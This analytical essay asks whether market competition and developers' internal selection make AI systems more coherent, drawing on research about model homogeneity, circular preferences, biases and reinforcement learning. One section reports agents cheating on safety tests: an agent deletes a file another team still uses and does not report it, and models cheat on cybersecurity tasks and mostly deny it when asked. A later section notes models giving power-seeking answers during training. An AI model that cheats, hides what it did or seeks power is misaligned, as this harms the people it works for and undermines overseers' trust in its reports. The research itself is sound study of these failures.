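Many questions have no correct answer, so agreement among models on them is harder to explain by accuracy. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. Nearly identical texts score close to 1.

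Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When Jiang and colleagues asked for an advertisement for phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our." The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

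Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to share a topic, vocabulary and format. When they compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas but responded to the same request, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so the models probably repeat each other's ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

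The two groups also disagree about the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters, in which time is a river or a weaver. In new answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80 percent mentioned a river, while the other comparisons used many images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, but they could increase the variety just by changing the prompt.

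*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 21 models with those of 15,000 people in five countries. The people chose between responses to everyday requests that reflected different values, such as religious or secular ones, and the researchers classified the models' answers to the same requests. People's choices varied widely within each country, but all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression when answering in English. The models' answers matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

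The models could express other values if asked. When Zhang and colleagues collected four answers to a request separately, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When they told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60 percent. Most customers get the default answers, so this variety doesn't count as variation between products, but it means a developer could make a product with unusual values without training a new base model. It is unclear whether an unusually coherent product would be as easy to make, since a prompt can change what a model prefers without making its choices more consistent.

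### What counts as too much agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the most general objection to this research in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that one can say models agree too much only by assuming how independent models would behave, and that different reasonable assumptions give very different results. The critics include Manish Raghavan, who helped to define algorithmic monoculture, and Nikhil Garg, who worked on the study of correlated errors.

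A simple baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly, they should both be right on 49 percent and both be wrong on 9 percent, for a total of 58 percent. But suppose half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 95 percent of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 45 percent right. Even if the models err independently on every question, this difference in difficulty raises the total from 58 to about 70 percent.

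Jo and colleagues allow for this with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues apply the formula to each answer option separately, so it also accounts for tempting wrong answers. With this baseline, most of the excess agreement among the Helm models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

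This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the formula estimates how hard a question is from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess agreement because the calculation treated any question that all the models got wrong as very hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models showed up only when the researchers added other companies' models. A monoculture can therefore go undetected if there is no different model to compare it with. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

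The larger and more varied collection of models on Hugging Face gave a clearer result. The models formed two groups. The models' origins, such as their family or contributor, fitted these groups better than their overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects, which didn't match the groups. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models.

The choice of baseline matters less to the argument about selection than this dispute suggests, because selection depends on how much systems actually differ, regardless of how much independent systems would have differed. If every model gives the same plausible wrong answer, customers can't choose one that avoids it, whatever the cause. The baseline does matter for explaining the similarity and predicting whether new developers would bring new variation.

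### Why models are alike

At least four things could make models behave alike: converging on correct answers, learning from the same data, being trained towards the same targets, and copying each other.

Convergence on correct answers would be harmless. If coherent preferences are a kind of correct answer, it would also support the view that AI systems will become coherent. But it can't explain why models share metaphors, and it explains shared wrong answers only where the answer key is wrong.

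Shared training data is consistent with more of the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing data reliably makes systems fail together, and most developers use much of the same public text. Spiro offers weak evidence that the models' biases came from people. Across five subject areas, human forecasters' errors before the launch of ChatGPT followed much the same pattern as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87, but five subject areas are too few to rely on, and the pattern disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

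Training targets could narrow the answers further. Developers often use reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set and found that reward models' scores matched people's ratings less closely when several answers were about equally good. If a reward model consistently scores one of those answers highest, training will make the model being trained more likely to give that answer and less likely to give the others. Developers who use similar reward models, or hire similar people to rate answers, will push their models in the same direction without looking at each other's products.

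Copying is the hardest explanation to test from answers alone. Jiang and colleagues mention training on other models' text as a possible cause but leave the question open. DeepSeek-V3 was as similar to a model from Alibaba as it was to GPT-4o (0.81), so its similarity to GPT-4o does not by itself show distillation. Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors is also ambiguous. Accurate models may have learned the same things from the same data, or some may be accurate because their developers distilled leading models.

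A new developer with its own data could restore some variation if AI systems behave alike because of common data, but not if they behave alike because all developers aim for the same targets.

### How much cheating rates differ

AI models can behave very differently despite sharing so much. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

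| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also ranks open-weight models from Moonshot and Z.ai among the worst. If these companies did distill Claude, as US agencies allege, their models did not pick up its low rate of cheating. The companies may have collected only coding and reasoning examples, or their later training may have encouraged cheating again.

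Google's models alone cover most of the range of cheating rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google presumably used much of the same data and know-how to make both. Models with a shared origin therefore don't necessarily behave alike in every respect.

Models looked more alike in an earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which covered only OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Two other OpenAI models tried in 11.4 and 12.6 percent of runs, and two Anthropic models in 7.8 and 9.1 percent.

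OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in July but less in Gray Swan's December test. Both the models and the tasks had changed, so either could explain the reversal. Selection requires a trait to stay linked to success over many rounds, and a ranking that reverses this quickly gives customers little basis for choosing between developers.

Cheating is also a separate trait from incoherence, since an agent that cheats whenever this improves its score may have perfectly consistent preferences. The cheating rates show that models can differ greatly in a trait that developers know about and can measure. Few developers publish measurements of coherence, so we can't assume that coherence varies as much.

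### Inconsistent preferences and inconsistent answers

Researchers use "incoherence" for two faults, circular preferences and inconsistent answers. A model with circular preferences may make the same circular choices every time. A model with inconsistent answers replies differently when someone repeats a question, though it may have a sensible order of preferences that it follows unreliably. The money pump concerns circular preferences, although unreliable choices can also waste money.

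A single round of questions can't distinguish the two faults, but repeating the questions can. Suppose one model ranks A above B above C and follows this order in 80 percent of its choices. Another has a circular preference and follows it in 80 percent of its choices. A tester asks for all three comparisons, either once each or five times each, and in the second case takes the majority answer:

| Model | Circular result, asked once | Circular result, majority of five |
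|---|---|---|
| Consistent order, followed unreliably | 16% | 5% |
| Circular preference, followed unreliably | 52% | 84% |

Taking a majority removes much of the noise, which helps the first model but makes the second worse, because the second then follows its circular preference more consistently. A developer could therefore make a model more reliable and easier to exploit at the same time.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, studies inconsistent answers. It divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

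average squared error = bias² + variance

The paper defines incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. By this definition, a model that makes the same circular choices every time has an incoherence of 0.

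Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. In several experiments, larger models' errors were also more incoherent than smaller models' errors, especially on hard tasks. A larger model can be more incoherent and still less erratic overall, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 50 to 67 percent.

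The finding gives less reason to expect that more capable systems will automatically pursue goals more steadily. It applies to many models, which suggests that unreliability on long tasks is common. But customers can see when an agent fails at a long task and compare how often different agents fail. If companies' agents differ in reliability, competition could reduce this kind of inconsistency more easily than it could reduce circular preferences that rarely come up.

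### Coherent preferences that converge

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving money or a political change, and asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, since models often favor whichever option comes first. They then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

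P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The further apart two outcomes are in utility, the more reliably a model should choose the better one. If a model's preferences are circular, no assignment of utilities will fit them well.

The fit improved as models became more capable, and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the triples checked were circular. This trend is consistent with the view that AI systems become coherent, but it came from how developers built the models and did not require incoherent models to lose customers. It also leaves little variation in circularity for competition to select on. If all leading models make circular choices in fewer than 1 percent of cases, their rates differ by less than one percentage point.

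Averaging over both orders hides one source of inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. The choices were also hypothetical and short, so the results don't establish that a model would stay consistent through months of trading or negotiation. But *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yi Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that when AI models judged other models' answers, their judgments were sometimes circular, so a model's place in the ranking depended on which opponent the researchers used for comparison. Developers use such judges in training, so these inconsistencies can affect other models.

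Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable. This convergence in preferences isn't evidence that the models share incoherence, because two coherent models can have the same preferences.

Shared incoherence would mean that different models make the same circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The direction of the circles would help to separate this from noise. Two models that rate A, B and C almost equally and choose nearly at random may both produce a circle, but the circles will run in the same direction only about half the time. If the directions matched in 90 percent of cases, a common cause would be likely. Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities between models but didn't compare the direction of their circular choices.

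### Biases that follow the base model

The best evidence that models inherit irrational choices comes from work on cognitive biases, systematic errors in judgment that psychologists first described in people. One of them, the certainty effect, violates expected utility theory. Many people prefer a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose the same prize both times.

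Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky investigated where such biases come from in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, repeating every combination several times with different random seeds. They measured more than 30 biases in each resulting model. Random seeds made some difference, but models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

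Tamura and colleagues' study of model families did not establish whether a model's preferences stay about as consistent as its parent's during fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of a model's irrational choices remain similar to its parent's.

Their main comparison may exaggerate the influence of the base model, because OLMo and T5 are unusually different. T5 is several years older and has a different kind of architecture. Two current base models that share most of their design and much of their data might start with more similar biases, so fine-tuning would account for more of the remaining differences. OLMo and T5 are also far smaller than today's leading models.

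If the result holds for current models, someone who switches from one Qwen-based assistant to another will probably encounter many of the same biases. Switching to another family would give them more choice only if that family's base model hadn't learned the same biases from the same public text.

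## Selection inside a single developer

A developer can train a base model's biases away before any customer uses the model. People who expect competition to make AI systems coherent can therefore answer the objection about copying by arguing that most selection happens inside companies. During training, a model produces many answers, and the developer's software makes the kinds that score well more likely. Developers also run many training experiments and release the results of only a few. If this internal selection favors coherence, identical products from five companies could all become more coherent, even though customers never had a choice between different systems.

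### Selection among a model's own answers

Much of this selection happens during reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model answers the same question several times. A program scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns one point, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. An idealized version of this process follows the replicator equation, with a model's possible answers in place of companies' strategies.

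This kind of selection still needs variation, which comes from the model itself. If the eight answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model has to succeed before it learns. They trained very small language models on 9 million text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice.

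Reinforcement learning usually taught the switch to models that already tried the hammer fairly often. But when the switch occurred in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training made models use the hammer less, because using the key kept earning rewards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups in which at least one attempt was likely to use the hammer and win. A run with about 35 such groups had a 50 percent chance of learning the switch, and a run with about 80 had a 90 percent chance. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare to learn.

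The threshold of 35 successful groups may be different for large models. If a better answer turns up in 1 percent of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains it about 15 percent of the time, so a run needs about 240 groups to reach that threshold. If it turns up in 0.01 percent of attempts, the run needs about 22,000. Reinforcement learning should therefore correct unreliable choices more easily than a firm circular preference, because a model that prefers C to A in 80 percent of attempts still produces plenty of alternatives to reinforce, and one that makes the same choice every time produces none.

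A developer can get around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples of the behavior it wants. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) did this with about 1,800 economic problems, 75 of which concerned the certainty effect. Without this step, reinforcement learning never fully settled. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes a base model's output much less than fine-tuning on examples or distillation does.

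A circular preference also involves at least three choices, whereas training usually scores one answer at a time. The scores can still break the circle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers, normally assume the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Here r is an answer's score. Since each answer has a single score, the reward model can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If two thirds of raters preferred A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A, the best-fitting scores would all be equal and wouldn't show the circular preference. Some newer training methods don't assume a single score and so allow circular preferences. According to the survey, nobody has applied the standard economic tests of consistency to models trained this way.

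A reward model whose rankings can't be circular still ranks only the answers it scores, so a language model might learn to write better emails and still make circular choices between investments. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that current training methods produce rewards but don't enforce coherence. It proposes testing and training for coherence separately, which needs no answer key because the test only compares a model's choices with each other.

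### Selection among experiments

Developers also choose among whole training runs. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems that struggle to survive.

A developer choosing among its own experiments can select much more strongly than the market does. If it runs 100 experiments and keeps the one with the highest test score, that score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If coherence has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the winner will be about 0.75 standard deviations more coherent than average. Customers who picked the best of five rival products by the same score would gain only about 0.35 standard deviations. If coherence is unrelated to the score, the developer gains no coherence, however many experiments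 it runs.

Training can change traits that the developer isn't trying to select. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested versions of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in its training. RLVR is reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The study used 76 tasks and looked for answers in which the model pursued things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power. The numbers of tasks with such answers were:

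| Stage of training | Tasks, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 19 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 450 | 27 |
| Final model | 9 |

A developer who stopped at step 200 would have released a model that gave such answers almost four times as often as the final model. The tasks don't measure coherence, and results from one model don't establish a general pattern. But coherence could rise and fall in the same way while a developer watches only scores on mathematics and programming.

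### Whether training makes choices more consistent

Some evidence suggests that training on mathematics also makes models choose more consistently outside mathematics. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as a 70 percent chance of 100 dollars and a smaller but safer prize. They varied the order of the options, whether the gamble involved gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. These variations had little effect on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, but conversational models often switched their choice when the order of the options changed.

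If a model always prefers the option it reads first, a trader could run a money pump by offering it "C or A", then "B or C", then "A or B". Removing this bias would eliminate one source of circular choices.

Pairs of open models suggest that mathematical training causes the difference. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning models, while the ordinary version behaved like the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues found similar differences for Qwen3-30B and OLMo-3-7B. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since the mathematical versions may also have had different fine-tuning. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles. It compared the models with an agent that always picks the highest average payoff, but a cautious agent that accepts a lower average payoff for more certainty can be just as coherent.

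The improvement may not extend to problems that don't look like mathematics. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 equivalent options described as either gains or losses. When the problems were purely mathematical, both models identified the options as equivalent every time. In scenarios written in ordinary language, the gain or loss wording influenced their choices. Ge and colleagues stated the payoffs and probabilities outright or listed past results, which may have prompted their reasoning models to calculate.

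Reinforcement learning made the choices of the small models trained on the chest game more consistent, though the reward depended directly on those choices. After two failures with the key, the share of choices that went to the hammer rose from 56 to 77 percent in games where locks seldom changed. After only one failure, when it was still better to try the key again, the hammer's share fell from 22 to 10 percent.

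Current models already give fairly coherent answers when researchers ask what they prefer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found few circular choices, though it treats coherence about economic matters as separate from indifference to irrelevant details. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of further choices, with model averages between 93.4 and 95.6 percent. The study nevertheless reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. Training could therefore make a model's stated choices consistent without making it pursue what it says it prefers.

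### Breeding instead of natural selection

Selection inside a company resembles breeding more than selection in the wild. Boudry and Friederich distinguish blind selection, which nobody directs, from selection guided by someone with a purpose. They count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most cats choose their own mates and so are only partly domesticated, but dogs usually qualify, and so do today's AI models. They object that Hendrycks predicts selfish AI by applying the results of blind selection to a guided process.

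This argument is based on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Godfrey-Smith places processes along several dimensions rather than sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. These dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly success changes with small modifications, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. Animals that inherit small random mutations are a standard case of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they don't mutate, although some spread faster than others.

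AI development also differs greatly from the standard case of natural selection. Designers make large, deliberate changes, borrow from other lineages and choose the results they want. Boudry and Friederich think this last difference matters most, but they warn that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible.

Breeders have mostly selected for traits they could see. Because they didn't understand the genetics, they sometimes got unwelcome surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties. Müller and colleagues argue that AI developers, similarly, can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but replies that breeders have always worked this way. If a developer never tests for circular preferences, nobody is guiding selection for or against them.

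Customers may not provide much guidance either. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition between airlines helped make flying safer, because passengers care about crashes and hear about them. But a company whose AI agent loses 2 percent of its budget on pointless trades may never notice, and it has little reason to publish the loss if it does.

Developers want coherence in some respects but not in others. An accounting agent should value a dollar the same on Monday as on Tuesday. But it should abandon a project when its user cancels it, and it shouldn't pursue one user's aims while working for another. Boudry describes the goals of current AI systems as narrow and dependent on context. Guided selection could keep them that way while making systems more consistent within each task. This possibility is less reassuring for agents that work alone for days or weeks, since buyers will want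 them to pursue the same goal throughout.

Deference to users can itself lead to circular choices. Suppose three employees with different but consistent preferences take turns instructing the same purchasing agent. The first has it pay to swap A for C, the second to swap C for B, and the third to swap B for A. Each instruction made sense to the person who gave it, but the company has paid three times and owns what it had at the start. If the developer trained the agent to obey its current user, the agent is behaving as intended.

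### Secrets and selective copying

Internal selection doesn't depend on differences between developers, but several forces keep creating such differences. One is that companies can't copy what they can't see. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described how it trains the model that suggests code as users type. It rewards suggestions that users accept and penalizes those they reject. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. Rivals can imitate the method but don't have the data on Cursor's users.

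Developers also keep some models to themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but said it wouldn't release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Until a company sells access to a model, competitors can't train on its answers and customers can't choose it. The model therefore isn't subject to market selection, though the company can use it to train one that it does sell.

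Companies that can see everything a rival does may still copy different parts of it. Alchian expected imitators to create variety by making mistakes, but they can also create it by choosing what to copy. Southwest Airlines succeeded with practices such as using a single type of aircraft, flying to secondary airports and selling tickets directly, and its competitors copied different combinations of these. Balachandran and Clement (2025), in *When mimicry leads to divergence*, argue that a company copies a practice more readily if it would fit with the company's other activities in the same way as it fits with the rival's. At some airlines, for example, the choice of aircraft is closely tied to maintenance, and at others to marketing. An airline of the first kind can't easily predict the effects of copying the fleet of an airline of the second kind.

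Balachandran and Clement tested this on professional teams that play the video game DOTA 2. Each team has five players with different roles, and before a match the team picks a character, or "hero", for each player from more than a hundred. An earlier draft, *Partial Imitation of Competitors due to Asymmetries in Internal Interdependencies* (2024), describes the data, which cover 13,874 matches between 2014 and 2017. Tournaments assigned teams to groups at random, so teams didn't choose which opponents they would observe. This is a major advantage over most studies of companies, because companies usually choose whom to watch.

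Balachandran and Clement measured how often the player in each role acted together with each teammate, then compared this pattern with the same role's pattern on the team's last 20 opponents. Teams tended to pick heroes that recent opponents had used in the same role. This tendency was about 27 percent weaker when the patterns differed by one more standard deviation. The difference mattered less if teammates communicated a lot or had often played together, probably because they could better predict how a new hero would fit in.

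The study is good evidence that competitors copy selectively, but it doesn't measure whether the teams became more varied overall. A choice of hero for one match is also much easier to reverse than a choice of how to train an AI model. That might make AI developers even more careful to copy only what fits.

Selective copying can preserve much of the variation among systems. Suppose ten independent components contribute equally to a system's coherence, and every other developer copies five of them from a fairly typical leader. If all the followers copy the same five, half of the variance among them remains. If each copies a different random five, three quarters remains on average. If the leader's components are more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the average, copying a random five increases the variance. Imitators may also learn different things afterwards. *Revisiting the imitation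 assumption* simulates companies that keep refining what they have copied, and finds that imitation can increase the differences in their performance.

### Different agents built on one model

Companies can create further variation without training a model by changing the agent framework, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and controls when the model is called. For example, a framework could make a model rank all the options once and then follow that ranking, which would prevent circular choices even if the model was prone to them. Customers could then choose between more and less coherent agents built on the same model.

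Developers can also automate selection among agents. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of programming agents. The system picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Over many rounds, the agents' success rate on one test rose from 20 to 50 percent, although the underlying language model stayed the same. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards uncontrolled evolution, but Boudry replies that humans still set the tests that determine which agents have successors.

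Boudry replies similarly to the objection that many users modify AI for their own purposes. Crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose different tastes produced different breeds. Having many independent users should likewise make AI systems less likely to all end up with the same character.

The gains from a better framework, like those from fine-tuning a product, last only if somebody carries them into later models. Cursor can do this by using its users' choices about its suggestions as training data. In October 2025 it also released Composer, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to use its product's search and editing tools. When one company controls both the framework and the model, what works in one can shape the next version of the other. A company that rents access to another developer's model usually can't change the weights directly, so its improvements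 reach later models only if that developer learns about and adopts them.

### When developers select for the same things

Internal selection can raise coherence throughout an industry, but it can also lower it if developers copy each other's training methods. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) identifies three ingredients of reinforcement learning: a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. Developers can share all three. Many open-weight developers build on the same base models, use public collections of mathematics problems and reward correct answers. Developers also adopt each other's methods, as when Alibaba used DeepSeek's GRPO to train Qwen models.

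Ge and colleagues' experiment suggests that the type of training can affect a model's choices more than the company that made it. The choices of three reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with each other above 0.8. So did those of four conversational models, including one from each of the same three companies. Correlations between the two groups were typically 0.6 or lower. OpenAI's reasoning model therefore chose more like DeepSeek's reasoning model than like OpenAI's own conversational model.

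The reasoning models may resemble each other because they usually calculate the same correct answer. But this can't explain why the conversational models are alike, since their choices were far from those with the highest average payoff. Something the developers had in common seems to have given the conversational models similar faults.

Suppose every developer in the industry runs 100 experiments and keeps the one with the highest score on the same test, and that coherence again has a correlation of 0.3 with the score. If the experiments are independent, the variance of the winners' scores will be only about 18 percent of that among ordinary experiments, while the variance of their coherence will be about 93 percent of its ordinary level. One round of selection on a common target therefore makes developers' systems alike mainly in the traits that the developers measure.

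Over many rounds, the common direction matters more. If each round starts from the previous winner and the experiments vary as much as before, about 99 percent of developers will have more coherent systems after ten rounds than at the start. But suppose that raters prefer answers that repeat their own opinions, so that coherence has a correlation of −0.2 with the score. After ten rounds, about one developer in twenty will have a system as coherent as its first. With five developers, the chance that at least one offers such a system is about one in four.

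Experiments that all start from the same base model and data aren't independent. Every one of them may contain the same circular preference, in which case internal selection can't remove it either.

A shared target could also promote coherence. If one developer tested its models for circular choices and its rivals copied the test, they could all discard incoherent versions without any company first losing customers. They would need to keep changing the questions, though, because a model might otherwise learn to answer the test consistently and remain just as inconsistent elsewhere.
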